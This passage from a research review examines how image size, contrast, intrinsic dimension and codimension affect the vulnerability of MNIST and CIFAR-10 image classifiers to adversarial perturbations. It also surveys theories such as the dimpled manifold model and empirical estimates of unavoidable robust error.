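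They trained one network for each combination of the four sizes and 13 strengths of adversarial training, which ranged from none to a budget of about 2.9/255. They then attacked every network with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2/255. Saving an attacked image in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase a change this small, so the experiment measures the networks' sensitivity, not whether an attack would work in practice.

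Accuracy on clean images did not depend on their size. But with standard training, the sum of the absolute gradient entries grew in proportion to the image's width, and the share of labels that the attack changed also grew. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on size, and strong enough adversarial training removed it. Accuracy hardly fell until the dependence had almost disappeared, which happened at a perturbation budget of about 0.03/255 in training (converted from the paper's rescaled units).

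Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also plotted each network's accuracy against its vulnerability. With enough adversarial training, the curves for the four sizes overlapped, so a network for 256×256 images could achieve about the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness as one for 32×32 images. They concluded that adversarial training in effect recovers the original thumbnail. This agrees with the ℓ∞ version of the theorem for enlarged digits, which also applies to CIFAR-10.

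Imperceptible adversarial examples persisted even without the effect of size. Stronger adversarial training soon reduced accuracy, while many of the perturbations that fooled the networks were still invisible to people. CIFAR-10 classifiers evidently already have a weakness at 32×32, and standard training on enlarged images adds to it.

The added weakness appeared mainly on test images. On the training images, even with standard training, the gradients shrank after about 50 passes through the data until they no longer depended on image size. On the test images, they kept growing and were proportional to image width. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their large initial gradients away from the training images.

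Vulnerability also depended on the length of training. At 256×256, the loss on test images began to rise after 40 to 50 passes through the training data, although accuracy continued to improve. Networks taken at the point of lowest loss were slightly less accurate but considerably less vulnerable than those at the end of training. Some of the added vulnerability with large images therefore probably comes from training longer to gain the last few points of accuracy.

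### How copying pixels can leave a weakness

A single linear unit shows how standard training might leave a network vulnerable on enlarged images. Suppose the unit receives four copies of the same pixel. If all four weights are 0.5, the unit adds twice the pixel's value to its score. Weights of 3, −1, −1 and 1 give the same result on every clean enlarged image. But an attacker can change each copy separately. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can move the score by up to 2ε if the weights are equal and up to 6ε if they are unequal.

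Standard training does not favor equal weights. In a fully connected first layer, the four weights have identical inputs, so gradient descent gives them identical updates and any random initial differences between them remain. Larger blocks contain more copies, which leaves more of these differences for an attacker to use. Adversarial training can reduce the differences because the attack makes the pixels within a block unequal. A penalty on large weights also reduces them.

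This may explain why Tanay and Griffin found no increase in per-pixel fragility when they enlarged MNIST digits to 200×200. Their linear classifier had a strong penalty on large weights, and spreading weight evenly over nearly identical pixels keeps that penalty low. The algebra is more complicated for convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across the image, so the example only partly explains the other experiments.

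### The same size with different pictures

Shafahi and colleagues also used the enlarged digits to compare MNIST with CIFAR-10 at nearly the same n. A 56×56 digit has 3,136 values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. CIFAR-10 was far more vulnerable with both standard and adversarial training. The choice of unit makes almost no difference here because √n is 56 for the enlarged digits and 55.4 for CIFAR-10.

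Shafahi and colleagues attributed the gap to the density bound. Neighbouring pixels in a digit image are very similar, especially after enlargement, so digit images occupy a small part of the cube and have a large U. CIFAR-10 images are more varied and less concentrated. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that image complexity, rather than n, is largely responsible for the differences in how well adversarial training works on different datasets.

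The experiment is good evidence that n alone does not determine vulnerability. It is weaker evidence that complexity is the cause, because nobody varied complexity while keeping everything else fixed. The theorem for enlarged digits shows that protecting a 56×56 digit is exactly as hard per pixel as protecting a 28×28 one, so the comparison is much like comparing ordinary MNIST with CIFAR-10 on the per-pixel scale, with all the usual differences between the two datasets.

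*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared MNIST and CIFAR-10 models using LeNet, a fully connected network and ResNet-50. With each design, the MNIST models were more robust at every stage of training examined, except that the two ResNet-50 models were equally robust after the first pass through the data. This makes it less likely that the gap comes from one particular architecture, but it doesn't identify which property of the images matters.

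Contrast is one simple candidate, since MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white. Pan and Zufelt trained networks on MNIST at half, normal and double contrast, without changing the image size. Accuracy on clean images was about 98% in all three cases, but under attack at 2/255, accuracy at half contrast was 7 to 8 percentage points lower than at the other settings. With FGSM at 16/255, the gap grew to 33 points.

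Halving the contrast halves the distance between any two digits, so a fixed perturbation budget becomes twice as large relative to the differences between classes. MNIST's high contrast probably explains some of its advantage in robustness over CIFAR-10, regardless of how much complexity matters.

### Smaller and interpolated images

Sun and colleagues resized MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 over a range of sizes using bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby ones and, unlike copying pixels, can shrink an image as well as enlarge it. They trained networks with one convolutional layer for MNIST, three for SVHN and seven for CIFAR-10. To measure robustness, they took the images that a network classified correctly and counted how many it still classified correctly after the attack.

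Robustness generally fell as the images grew. But with every attack except CW, it also fell when the images became very small, so an intermediate size was the most robust. Sun and colleagues suggested that networks overfit on very small images, and noted that accuracy on clean test images also declined at those sizes. We would also expect this decline in accuracy if the images had lost the detail needed to recognise them.

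It is unclear whether the lower robustness at small sizes is real, because it did not appear under CW. In another experiment in the same paper, wider networks were more robust to FGSM and PGD but not to CW. Sun and colleagues concluded that the extra width brought no real robustness, but left open why the attacks gave different results. If CW is the more reliable test here too, smaller images were more robust throughout the range of sizes.

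Pan and Zufelt tested MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images at half size (14×14), original size and double size. Their MNIST network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, and it classified 98.4% of clean digits correctly at the original size. On both datasets, robustness fell as image size increased, and it was highest at 14×14 in all but one comparison. To explain this, they suggested that the larger images may have encouraged overfitting and that smaller images give the attacker fewer pixels to change.

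On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the original 32×32 images were more robust than both the 16×16 and 64×64 versions, for every attack and budget. Pan and Zufelt call this a "sweet spot", where images are large enough to recognise but too small to give the attacker much extra freedom. With 100 classes, many of them similar, the network relies on detail that shrinking the images removes.

Their CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence about the effect of size. The network reached 94.8% accuracy at 32×32, but they could not get above 65% on resized images when training from scratch, despite trying several settings. So they started from the weights of the 32×32 network instead, and suspected that the resulting classifiers underfitted the resized images, which would make them more vulnerable. The low accuracy at 64×64 probably came from a problem with training. Missing detail can't explain it, since enlargement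 removes almost nothing and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found no loss of accuracy even at 256×256.

Pan and Zufelt also tried cleaning the attacked images before classification, using either JPEG compression or total variation minimisation, which smooths an image while keeping its main edges. This often reversed the ranking at small budgets, with larger images doing better. For 14×14 digits, smoothing did more harm than the attacks at budgets up to 8/255. At 16/255, large images lost their advantage in several tests, and 14×14 digits did much better than 56×56 ones. On CIFAR-100, smoothing kept the 32×32 images ahead in almost every case, with a lead of 14 percentage points over 16×16 images at small budgets.

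A fifth resizing experiment, in *Deep Bayesian Image Set Classification* (2021), tested a defense that classifies a group of images together by voting. The paper reports no significant difference in the defense's performance when MNIST and CIFAR-10 images were larger or smaller than usual. However, voting may hide moderate differences. In one test with FGSM, the network classified 74.8% of individual attacked images correctly, while voting gave 100%. The paper also attributes the defense's poor results against DeepFool to the enlargement of MNIST digits, which is hard to reconcile with size having no effect.

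### What resizing leaves uncontrolled

Enlarging an image by copying or interpolating pixels adds no information about what it shows. The experiments with enlarged images therefore test whether networks handle redundant pixels well, and networks with standard training do not. The experiments do not test what happens when extra pixels add evidence about the class. Testing that requires photographs with real detail at each size, such as those Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later used at widths from 64 to 400 pixels.

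Shrinking has the opposite problem because it removes evidence. Sun and colleagues measured robustness only on correctly classified images, but this doesn't fully correct for the loss, because an image that a network still recognises after shrinking may be much closer to the decision boundary than before. Shrinking also turns a digit's thin strokes grey by blending them with the background, and Pan and Zufelt's experiments show that lower contrast makes digits easier to attack. The 14×14 digits did well despite this, so the underlying advantage of small digits may be larger than the measured advantage.

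Changing the image size also means changing the network. In the enlarged-MNIST experiment, the filters kept their size, so at 112×112 each first-layer filter covered a sixteenth as much of the digit as it had at the original size. The fully connected layer also had more weights to learn from the same number of images. Each time the image width doubled, Pan and Zufelt's CIFAR networks averaged four times as many positions before the final layer. Averaging shrinks gradients, so this should have favoured the larger images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' spaced filters come closest to a fair comparison.

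Which image size appears more robust can depend on whether the perturbation budget is measured in ℓ2 or per pixel. Pan and Zufelt used the same ℓ∞ budgets at every size. A budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.44 on a 14×14 digit, 0.88 at 28×28 and 1.76 at 56×56. Suppose that doubling an image's width raises the ℓ2 length a network can tolerate from 1 to 1.5. The network is then 50% more robust on the larger image in ℓ2, but 25% less robust per pixel. The per-pixel figure is more relevant to whether a perturbation is visible.

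### Looking for a size at which attacks become visible

None of these experiments found a size below which invisible attacks fail. The smallest digits that Pan and Zufelt tested have 196 values. *Incorrect by Construction* (2020) used even smaller inputs, reducing each MNIST digit to 30 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. A small network classified 72% of these inputs correctly. An automated solver then found a change that made the network label a 1 as a 7 without altering any number by more than 0.4. Small inputs can therefore have adversarial examples, but these numbers are not pixel values, so we can't tell from the 0.4 limit whether a person would notice the change.

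Gilmer and colleagues found that the average ℓ2 distance from an MNIST image to an error was 1.3, which is a per-pixel change of about 12/255 and easily visible. If that distance stayed the same as the digits grew, the change would be roughly 5.9/255 at 56×56 and 3.0/255 at 112×112. It would reach 2/255, the lower end of the likely threshold of visibility, at about 166×166.

As the digits grew, shorter perturbations were enough to fool Shafahi and colleagues' standard networks, so the real crossing point is probably at a smaller size. Fooling their adversarially trained networks took roughly the same per-pixel change at every size, so those networks would have no crossing point.

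For CIFAR-10, the crossing point would be far lower. Redgrave and Czajka's standard ResNet-18 typically failed at a per-pixel change of a little under 1/255. Again assuming a fixed ℓ2 distance, that change would double to a little under 2/255 at 16×16 and reach nearly 4/255 at 8×8. Pan and Zufelt's results suggest that these estimates are too high, since their CIFAR-100 networks became less robust at 16×16.

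The estimated crossing point is roughly n = 27,600 for enlarged digits, about 36 times the estimate of just under 768 for CIFAR-10. Both estimates are crude, and the visibility threshold comes from tests on much larger photographs, but better measurements are unlikely to close so wide a gap.

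## Intrinsic dimension and directions off the data, 2016–2024

An enlarged MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 thumbnail can have almost the same number of pixel values, n, and still differ greatly in how easily an attacker can fool their classifiers. Some researchers have concluded that n is the wrong number to use, because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixel values. A few dozen adjustments, such as leaning, stretching, thickening or curling the strokes, might produce nearly every handwritten 3, while random changes to the 784 pixels of an MNIST image almost never produce one.

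Each point on a crumpled sheet of paper has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the paper. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and many researchers believe that natural images lie on or near one in the n-dimensional input space. The number of dimensions of this surface is the intrinsic dimension, d. The other n − d directions lead off the surface to pictures that look like nothing in the dataset, and n − d is the codimension. Both numbers are properties of the images, separate from the dimension of the regions that a network assigns to each class.

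One group of explanations holds that vulnerability rises with d, and another that it rises with n − d.

### Estimates of intrinsic dimension

The most common estimators count neighbours. On a surface with d dimensions, doubling the radius around an image includes about 2^d times as many other images, so d can be estimated from how fast the count grows. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used a maximum likelihood version of this method with 3 to 20 neighbours per image. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, used it with five. They also tried local principal component analysis (PCA), which counts the directions in which a small group of similar images varies noticeably, and a variant of the neighbour method that needs only the two nearest neighbours.

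PCA on a whole dataset gives much higher estimates of dimension, because a curved surface only fits in a flat space with more dimensions than the surface has. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, counted the components needed to keep 95% of the variance. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) instead uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The model's corrections point back towards the data, so the directions in which it makes no correction run along the data.

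| Estimator | MNIST (n = 784) | CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072) | ImageNet (n = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, maximum likelihood | 13.4 | 27.7 | 26–43 |
| Two nearest neighbours | 14.9 | 31.7 | – |
| Local PCA | 38 | 9 | – |
| Diffusion model | 97 | – | – |
| PCA on the whole dataset, 95% of variance | 153 | 216 | – |

All the estimates are far below n, but they have little else in common. The neighbour-counting methods give CIFAR-10 about twice the intrinsic dimension of MNIST, while local PCA gives it a quarter of MNIST's. The argument that CIFAR-10 is more vulnerable because its intrinsic dimension is higher therefore depends on the choice of estimator.

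Codimension is much less sensitive to this choice. For ImageNet, subtracting 26 or 43 from 150,528 makes little difference, so codimension is almost equal to n. We can distinguish the two only by comparing datasets that have similar n and very different d, or by deliberately changing one of them.

Image size also affects d. Shrinking MNIST images from 28×28 to 12×12 lowered the diffusion method's estimate of d from 97 to 29.8, presumably because fine variations in the strokes disappeared.

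Accuracy on clean images seems to depend on the intrinsic dimension d rather than the number of pixel values n. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers on real and artificial data and found that the number of training images needed rose with d, while n had little effect. So if n matters for adversarial examples, accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal its effect.

### A nearest-neighbour argument for intrinsic dimension

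In *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2016), Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues studied the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. To fool it, an attacker can choose a training image z from another class and move the test image x straight towards z until z becomes its nearest neighbour. If z starts as the kth nearest neighbour, their theorem gives the fraction δ of the distance from x to z that the attacker has to cover.

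The proof draws a small ball around x and another around z, each just large enough to hold half a training image on average. Call their radii u and w, and let v be the distance from x to z. After x has moved a fraction δ of the way, consider the ball around its new position that just reaches z. This ball fits inside the two small ones together if

δ ≥ (v² − u²)/(v² − u² + w²).

The small balls hold one training image between them on average, so z is now the expected nearest neighbour.

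The intrinsic dimension enters through the radii. The number of training images within a distance r of x grows as r^d. A ball of radius v holds k images and a ball of radius u holds half an image, so u/v = (2k)^(−1/d). With enough training images w/v takes the same value, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − (2k)^(−2/d).

For the tenth nearest neighbour, the attacker has to cover 35% of the distance when d is 14, 13% when d is 43 and 6% when d is 100. This share falls because in high dimensions the tenth nearest image is hardly farther away than the nearest.

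Amsaleg and colleagues tested this on 10,000 to a billion points drawn from a normal distribution in 2 to 1,000 dimensions. The required fraction fell as the dimension and the number of points increased. It was mostly below the theoretical value up to about 100 dimensions and above it in higher dimensions, where even more points are needed for the theorem to apply. They then used a billion image descriptors of 128 numbers each, and only 22 of 10,000 test points had to be moved farther than the theoretical value.

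The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiments measured distances between features computed by a deep network (4,096 and 9,408 numbers per image) instead of between pixels. Test images with a higher local intrinsic dimension again needed smaller moves, although the trend was weaker than the theory predicts.

None of these experiments attacked a neural network. Amsaleg and colleagues conjecture that the trend extends to deep networks but do not prove it. The perturbations are also large at realistic values of d. The MNIST 7 and 9 that Goodfellow found unusually close together were 3.2 apart in ℓ2, and 35% of that distance is a change of 10/255 per pixel. The theorem concerns blends of two real images, whereas the perturbations that fool networks look like noise.

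### The geometry of codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, studied directions that lead off the data surface. If an attacker can move any image by up to ε, a robust classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the surface. This region is a tube with n dimensions, even if the surface has only two. A classifier can label the whole surface correctly and still be wrong in much of the tube.

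Their simplest example is a pair of concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, lying in a plane inside a larger space. The best boundary between them is a distance of 1 from each. The researchers trained networks on 1,000 random points per circle, then added dimensions to the space without changing the circles. Robustness to FGSM and BIM fell steadily as the codimension grew, even though the circles were densely sampled.

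They also measured the direction of the attacks. The table gives the share of FGSM perturbations that were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, and the share we would expect from random directions.

| Codimension | FGSM perturbations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | nearly 100% |

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell take these angles as support for their argument, but the fall in robustness is better evidence. At high codimension, the angles are weak evidence because nearly all random directions are also close to perpendicular. At low codimension, the perpendicular directions include the one that runs straight from one circle to the other, and moving between the circles changes the true class.

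A second example shows why adversarial training might not solve the problem. The classes are two flat squares, 20 units on a side and 2 units apart, with 450 training points in total arranged in grids. Balls of radius 1 around the training points cover both squares completely. For two-dimensional surfaces, the general formula in the paper limits the share of the tube that these balls cover to

(2π/n) × ε² × (number of training points)/(area).

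Here that comes to about 3.5/n, so the balls cover at most 29% of the tube in codimension 10, 3.5% in codimension 100 and 0.7% in codimension 500. A point near the edge of the tube falls inside a ball only if it is almost directly above a training point.

The formula doesn't prove that a network makes errors in the uncovered part, because a network may generalise well there. In the experiment it did not, as PGD training with a budget of 1 still left adversarial examples at distances below 1, and these distances shrank as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set to 1,682 and then 6,498 points helped, mostly at low codimension.

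A nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors on the squares at any codimension tested, so high codimension is not enough on its own to cause adversarial examples. The learning method matters too. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compared nearest neighbours with an adversarially trained network on MNIST. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, attacks designed for the network reduced its accuracy to 0%, while nearest neighbours still classified 78% of the same images correctly. This comparison favours nearest neighbours because the attacks were designed for the network. Attacks designed for nearest neighbours did succeed, but the resulting digits began to look like the target class.

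This result is compatible with Amsaleg and colleagues' finding that nearest-neighbour classifiers are vulnerable, although the two seem to conflict. Nearest-neighbour classifiers resist attack if the training images cover the surface densely, but the number of images needed grows exponentially with d. Covering ten positions along each of 14 dimensions would take 10¹⁴ images. Large d may therefore be why a nearest-neighbour classifier fails. A network can fail even with plenty of data, because the codimension is large.

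### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a mechanism for the network's failure. In their model, the boundary between two classes, such as cats and dogs, runs almost parallel to the surface of natural images, rather than crossing it at a steep angle far from most images on either side. Early in training, the boundary moves close to the whole surface, a stage they call clinging. It then develops shallow dimples that take it just above the images of one class and just below those of the other.

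Training allows this because the loss depends only on how the network labels points on the surface. If the network's score changes steeply in the perpendicular direction, a shallow dimple is enough to label an image correctly, and the boundary doesn't have to bend sharply between neighbouring images of different classes. An attacker then needs only a tiny perpendicular step to cross the boundary. The step looks like noise because it leads away from all natural images, including those of the target class.

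In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a two-layer network on points arranged like the squares of a chessboard on a flat sheet inside a cube. Vertical walls would have separated the colours with a wide margin, but the trained boundary stayed close to the sheet. The first phase is harder to see in high dimensions. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell over the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This distance was already small before training, as the theorems about random weights predict.

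The researchers also measured attacks on and off the data surface, which they estimated with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They used only planes and cars from CIFAR-10, and only goldfish and white sharks from ImageNet. They split each PGD perturbation into parts along the surface and perpendicular to it. In a separate experiment, they forced the attack to stay along the surface or perpendicular to it at every step. The table converts their length ratios into shares of squared length and adds the per-pixel changes.

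| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the estimated surface | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Share of squared length along the surface | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| The same share for a random perturbation | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Share of the effect on the network's scores | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Mean ℓ2 distance to an error, any direction | 1.01 (9.2/255) | 0.30 (1.4/255) | 0.15 (0.1/255) |
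| Mean ℓ2 distance to an error, along the surface | 3.68 (33/255) | 1.87 (8.6/255) | 0.85 (0.6/255) |

Attacks restricted to directions along the surface had to go about four to six times as far as unrestricted ones, while those restricted to perpendicular directions had to go only 1–3% farther. When amplified, the parts of the perturbations that lay along the surface made visual sense. For example, to turn an 8 into a 2, the perturbation darkened the strokes that close the loops.

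Counting dimensions explains most of these numbers. If only 3% of the squared gradient lies along the surface and the scores change linearly, the part along the surface produces 3% of the effect, and an attack confined to the surface has to go about six times as far (1/√0.03). Random perturbations would also lie mostly off the surface. The CIFAR-10 attacks were slightly more perpendicular to the surface than random perturbations would be, and the other two were less so. The measurements support the claim that most of an attacker's opportunities lie off the data, but they give little support for the claim that training makes the score especially steep there.

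The estimates of the surfaces are also rough. The paper reports that the reconstructed ImageNet pictures were on average 38.8 away from the originals in ℓ2, about 260 times the length of a typical perturbation. It also gives a mean squared error that implies a distance nearer 4, which is still 26 times that length. An autoencoder this inaccurate may give the wrong directions for the surface at a particular photograph.

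If the directions are roughly right, the results in the ImageNet column are hard to explain by movement off the data alone, because an attack along the data surface changed each pixel by about 0.6/255, which nobody would see.

### What training leaves behind

Melamed and colleagues proved a version of the codimension argument for two-layer ReLU networks, assuming that all the data lie in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a unit's weights by adding and subtracting multiples of training images. These multiples all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random initial values throughout training. An attacker can exploit this part by perturbing an image perpendicular to the subspace.

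The gradient off the data therefore has a length of at least √(a(n − d)/2n), where a is the share of hidden units active for the image. If half the units are active and nearly all directions lead off the data, this lower bound is about 0.5 at any image size. The theorem also gives a single perpendicular perturbation that can change the labels of many images. Its length is at most 8√2 × s/b × √(n/(n − d)), where s is the absolute value of the network's output for the image and b is the share of hidden units that are active and push the output towards the other class.

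The last factor is close to 1 for any ordinary image dataset, so raising the codimension from 98% to 99.9% of n hardly shortens the perturbation. Its length stays roughly fixed while √n grows, and this is what matters. The researchers argue that training nearly stops once the outputs are moderately large, so s should grow only slowly with n.

The theorem is useful mainly for its mechanism, because its constants are too large for practical use. With s = 1 and b = 1/4, the guaranteed perturbation has a length of about 45, or 30/255 per pixel on ImageNet. The change per pixel would fall to 2/255, where it becomes invisible, only for colour images over 3,000 pixels wide. The theorem also requires the codimension to be much larger than the number of hidden units, which limits an MNIST network to three units and an ImageNet network to about 200.

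This mechanism suggests two remedies, and Melamed and colleagues proved that both work in their setting. Starting with smaller random weights reduces the random component that remains after training, and penalizing large weights shrinks it.

Haldar and colleagues objected that the leftover weights would stop mattering if training continued to convergence, because the trained part of the weights keeps growing under the usual loss until the fixed part is negligible. They therefore proposed a different source of vulnerability. In their model, images form clusters, and each cluster has a small random shift in all n directions, including those perpendicular to the main variation. The shifts differ between clusters, so they help predict the label and the network learns to use them. An attacker can then imitate the shift of another cluster.

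They proved for two-layer networks that the perturbation needed for an error shrinks as the codimension grows, and that its ℓ∞ size approaches zero. The network still classifies clean images correctly. The result doesn't depend on the initial weights, but it assumes that each added direction carries a little information about the cluster. This resembles the independent evidence in the linear example, where extra pixels also helped both the classifier and the attacker.

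### Why removing dimensions may not help

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies, one of them on time series, in which using PCA to remove directions off the data before training didn't make classifiers more robust. This suggests that those directions aren't the only cause of adversarial vulnerability.

That is evidence against a simple version of the codimension argument, but PCA removes only linear redundancy. The 153 components that hold 95% of MNIST's variance are about ten times the intrinsic dimension found by counting neighbours. If the data lie on a 15-dimensional surface, 90% of the directions left after PCA still lead off it. PCA can also discard faint details that a classifier needs.

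Haldar and colleagues developed the second possibility into a theory. They treat high-variance directions as lying on the data and low-variance directions as lying off it. Suppose a classifier must distinguish birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but a few insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies less and separates the rest. A good classifier would use both features and keep a wide margin.

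Gradient descent learns the two features at different speeds. Its steps must be small enough for the high-variance direction, where the loss curves most sharply, so progress in the other direction is slower by a factor equal to the ratio of the variances. If wing length has ten times the standard deviation of the beak feature, the beak takes about 100 times as many steps to learn. The network can reach high accuracy long before then, with a boundary that depends mostly on wing length and passes close to many animals. If wing length alone separated the classes, the slow direction would not matter. The proofs cover logistic regression and two-layer linear networks.

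Tanay and Griffin also attributed vulnerability to directions in which the data vary little, but their fragile classifiers relied on those directions too much, whereas these classifiers rely on them too little.

The theory predicts that networks become more robust if standard training continues long after they reach high accuracy. Haldar and colleagues report large gains for convolutional networks. After 1,000 passes through the data with an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the curvature, accuracy under PGD with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST. After 4,000 passes with an ordinary optimiser, it reached about 60% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The gains disappeared when the networks used batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals during training.

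The CIFAR-10 figure would be remarkable, since standard networks usually score 0% at this budget and the paper reports 47% for a network trained with PGD. But it needs a stronger test than PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss. After thousands of training passes, the loss may be so close to zero that its gradient is too small to compute accurately, and the attack can then fail even though errors are nearby. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack would be more convincing. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found the opposite trend on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, where longer training made networks more vulnerable.

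### Errors on the data

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) confirmed in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the surface of natural images. They also found adversarial examples by searching along the surface, using an image generator to approximate it where they didn't know its exact shape. No account based on codimension alone can explain the examples on the surface.

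These behaved like ordinary mistakes. Networks that were more robust to them also classified new images better, and training on them improved accuracy. Robustness to unrestricted attacks was separate from accuracy, and it did not fall when more training data made a given network more accurate.

The two-spheres experiment also found errors on the data, which had a codimension of only 1. The researchers who made the codimension argument reply that the spheres had too few training points for their dimension. This implies that intrinsic dimension matters, because covering a 499-dimensional sphere takes an impossibly large number of points.

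A trained network probably makes errors both on the data surface and off it. Errors on the surface should become rarer with better learning and more images, and should be harder to avoid when d is large. Errors off the surface are usually closer, and more data from the same surface may do little to remove them.

### What happens when an image is merely enlarged

Enlarging a picture by copying its pixels distinguishes the two accounts because it raises the codimension without changing the intrinsic dimension d. A 28×28 digit enlarged this way to 112×112 has 12,544 values, but all such digits lie in a flat subspace of at most 784 dimensions, so at least fifteen sixteenths of the directions lead off the data. The table shows what each account implies about the per-pixel change that causes an error.

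| Account | What copying changes | Per-pixel change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Amsaleg and colleagues | nothing relevant, since all distances grow together | the same |
| Khoury and Hadfield-Menell | the codimension rises | smaller, at no stated rate |
| Shamir and colleagues | the network has more directions off the data to exploit | smaller, at no stated rate |
| Melamed and colleagues | the new directions keep their random initial weights | smaller, roughly as 1/√n, unless those weights start small or a penalty shrinks them |
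| Haldar and colleagues, on the dimension gap | the codimension rises | smaller |
| Haldar and colleagues, on slow learning | nothing relevant, since variances within the data keep their ratios | the same |

Haldar and colleagues predict that training on images with needlessly high resolution will increase vulnerability. Their theorem doesn't quite establish this for copied pixels. Exact copies have no shift in the new directions, so by their own objection to Melamed and colleagues, the weakness should fade as training converges. The prediction is more likely to hold for real enlargements, in which noise or compression adds faint traces in those directions.

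In the experiments on enlarged MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, standard networks failed at smaller per-pixel changes as the images grew. This favours the accounts based on codimension. The leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues describe are a more general form of the unequal weights on copied pixels, which adversarial training and a penalty on large weights can both reduce.

Codimension doesn't explain why CIFAR-10 is far more vulnerable than 56×56 digit images, since their codimensions are similar, at roughly 3,040 and 3,120. Intrinsic dimension is at least higher for the more vulnerable dataset, if the estimators that count neighbours can be trusted.

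Results from photographs with real detail at every size are harder to interpret. Sharper photographs have a higher codimension, but they may also have a higher intrinsic dimension, as the MNIST estimates at 12×12 and 28×28 suggest. If such photographs turn out to be easier to attack at larger sizes, either the higher codimension or the higher intrinsic dimension could explain it.

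## How robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 allow a classifier to be, 2019–2026

A classifier may fail under attack because it learned badly or because no classifier could do better on those images. The theorems based on concentration of measure support the second explanation, but they rest on assumptions that nobody has confirmed for real photographs. From 2019 onwards, researchers examined MNIST and CIFAR-10 directly to find the minimum error any classifier must have at the usual perturbation budgets.

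### Estimating concentration from samples

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, treated this as a search problem. If a classifier mislabels every image in some region of the input space, an attacker with budget ε can cause a mistake on any image within ε of that region, an area called the region's ε-expansion. If every classifier mislabels at least a share α of images, the unavoidable error under attack is the smallest share of images found in the ε-expansion of any region that holds at least α of them.

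Nobody can calculate this number exactly, because the probability distribution of handwritten digits is unknown and there are too many regions to check. The researchers therefore estimated probabilities by counting images in the dataset, and considered only regions with a simple shape. For ℓ∞ attacks, they enclosed the densest clusters of images in boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then expanded that region by ε, so that it extended into the boxes, and used the share of images it covered as their estimate.

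Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a single flat boundary and treated everything on one side as the error region. They proved that for some Gaussian distributions no other region expands more slowly. Distances to a flat boundary are also easy to compute. If the boundary is w·x + b = 0, the ℓ∞ distance to it from an image on the correct side is (w·x + b)/(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Their algorithm tries the directions in which the images vary most, and modified versions of them, and places each boundary so that a share α of the images falls in the error region.

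Average brightness shows why such a region can expand slowly. Suppose a classifier makes mistakes only on pictures whose average brightness is above some cutoff. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can raise the average by no more than that, so only pictures just below the cutoff become vulnerable. Photographs differ in average brightness by much more than 8/255. If pixel values were independent and evenly spread, as in the simplest case of the cube theorem, the average of 3,072 values would have a standard deviation of only 1.3/255, and the attacker could push almost any picture over the cutoff.

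Prescott and colleagues checked both methods on artificial data with a known answer, made of 784 independent normal values. With α at one half and a budget of one standard deviation, the correct expansion is 84.13%. The flat boundary gave 84.18%, while the smallest expansion found with boxes was 100%. The table gives both groups' estimates for real images, measured on images they had not used to choose the region.

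| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Assumed error without attack | Unavoidable error, boxes | Unavoidable error, flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | at least 1% | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | at least 1% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | at least 5% | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least 5% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | at least 5% | 28.83% | 7.34% |

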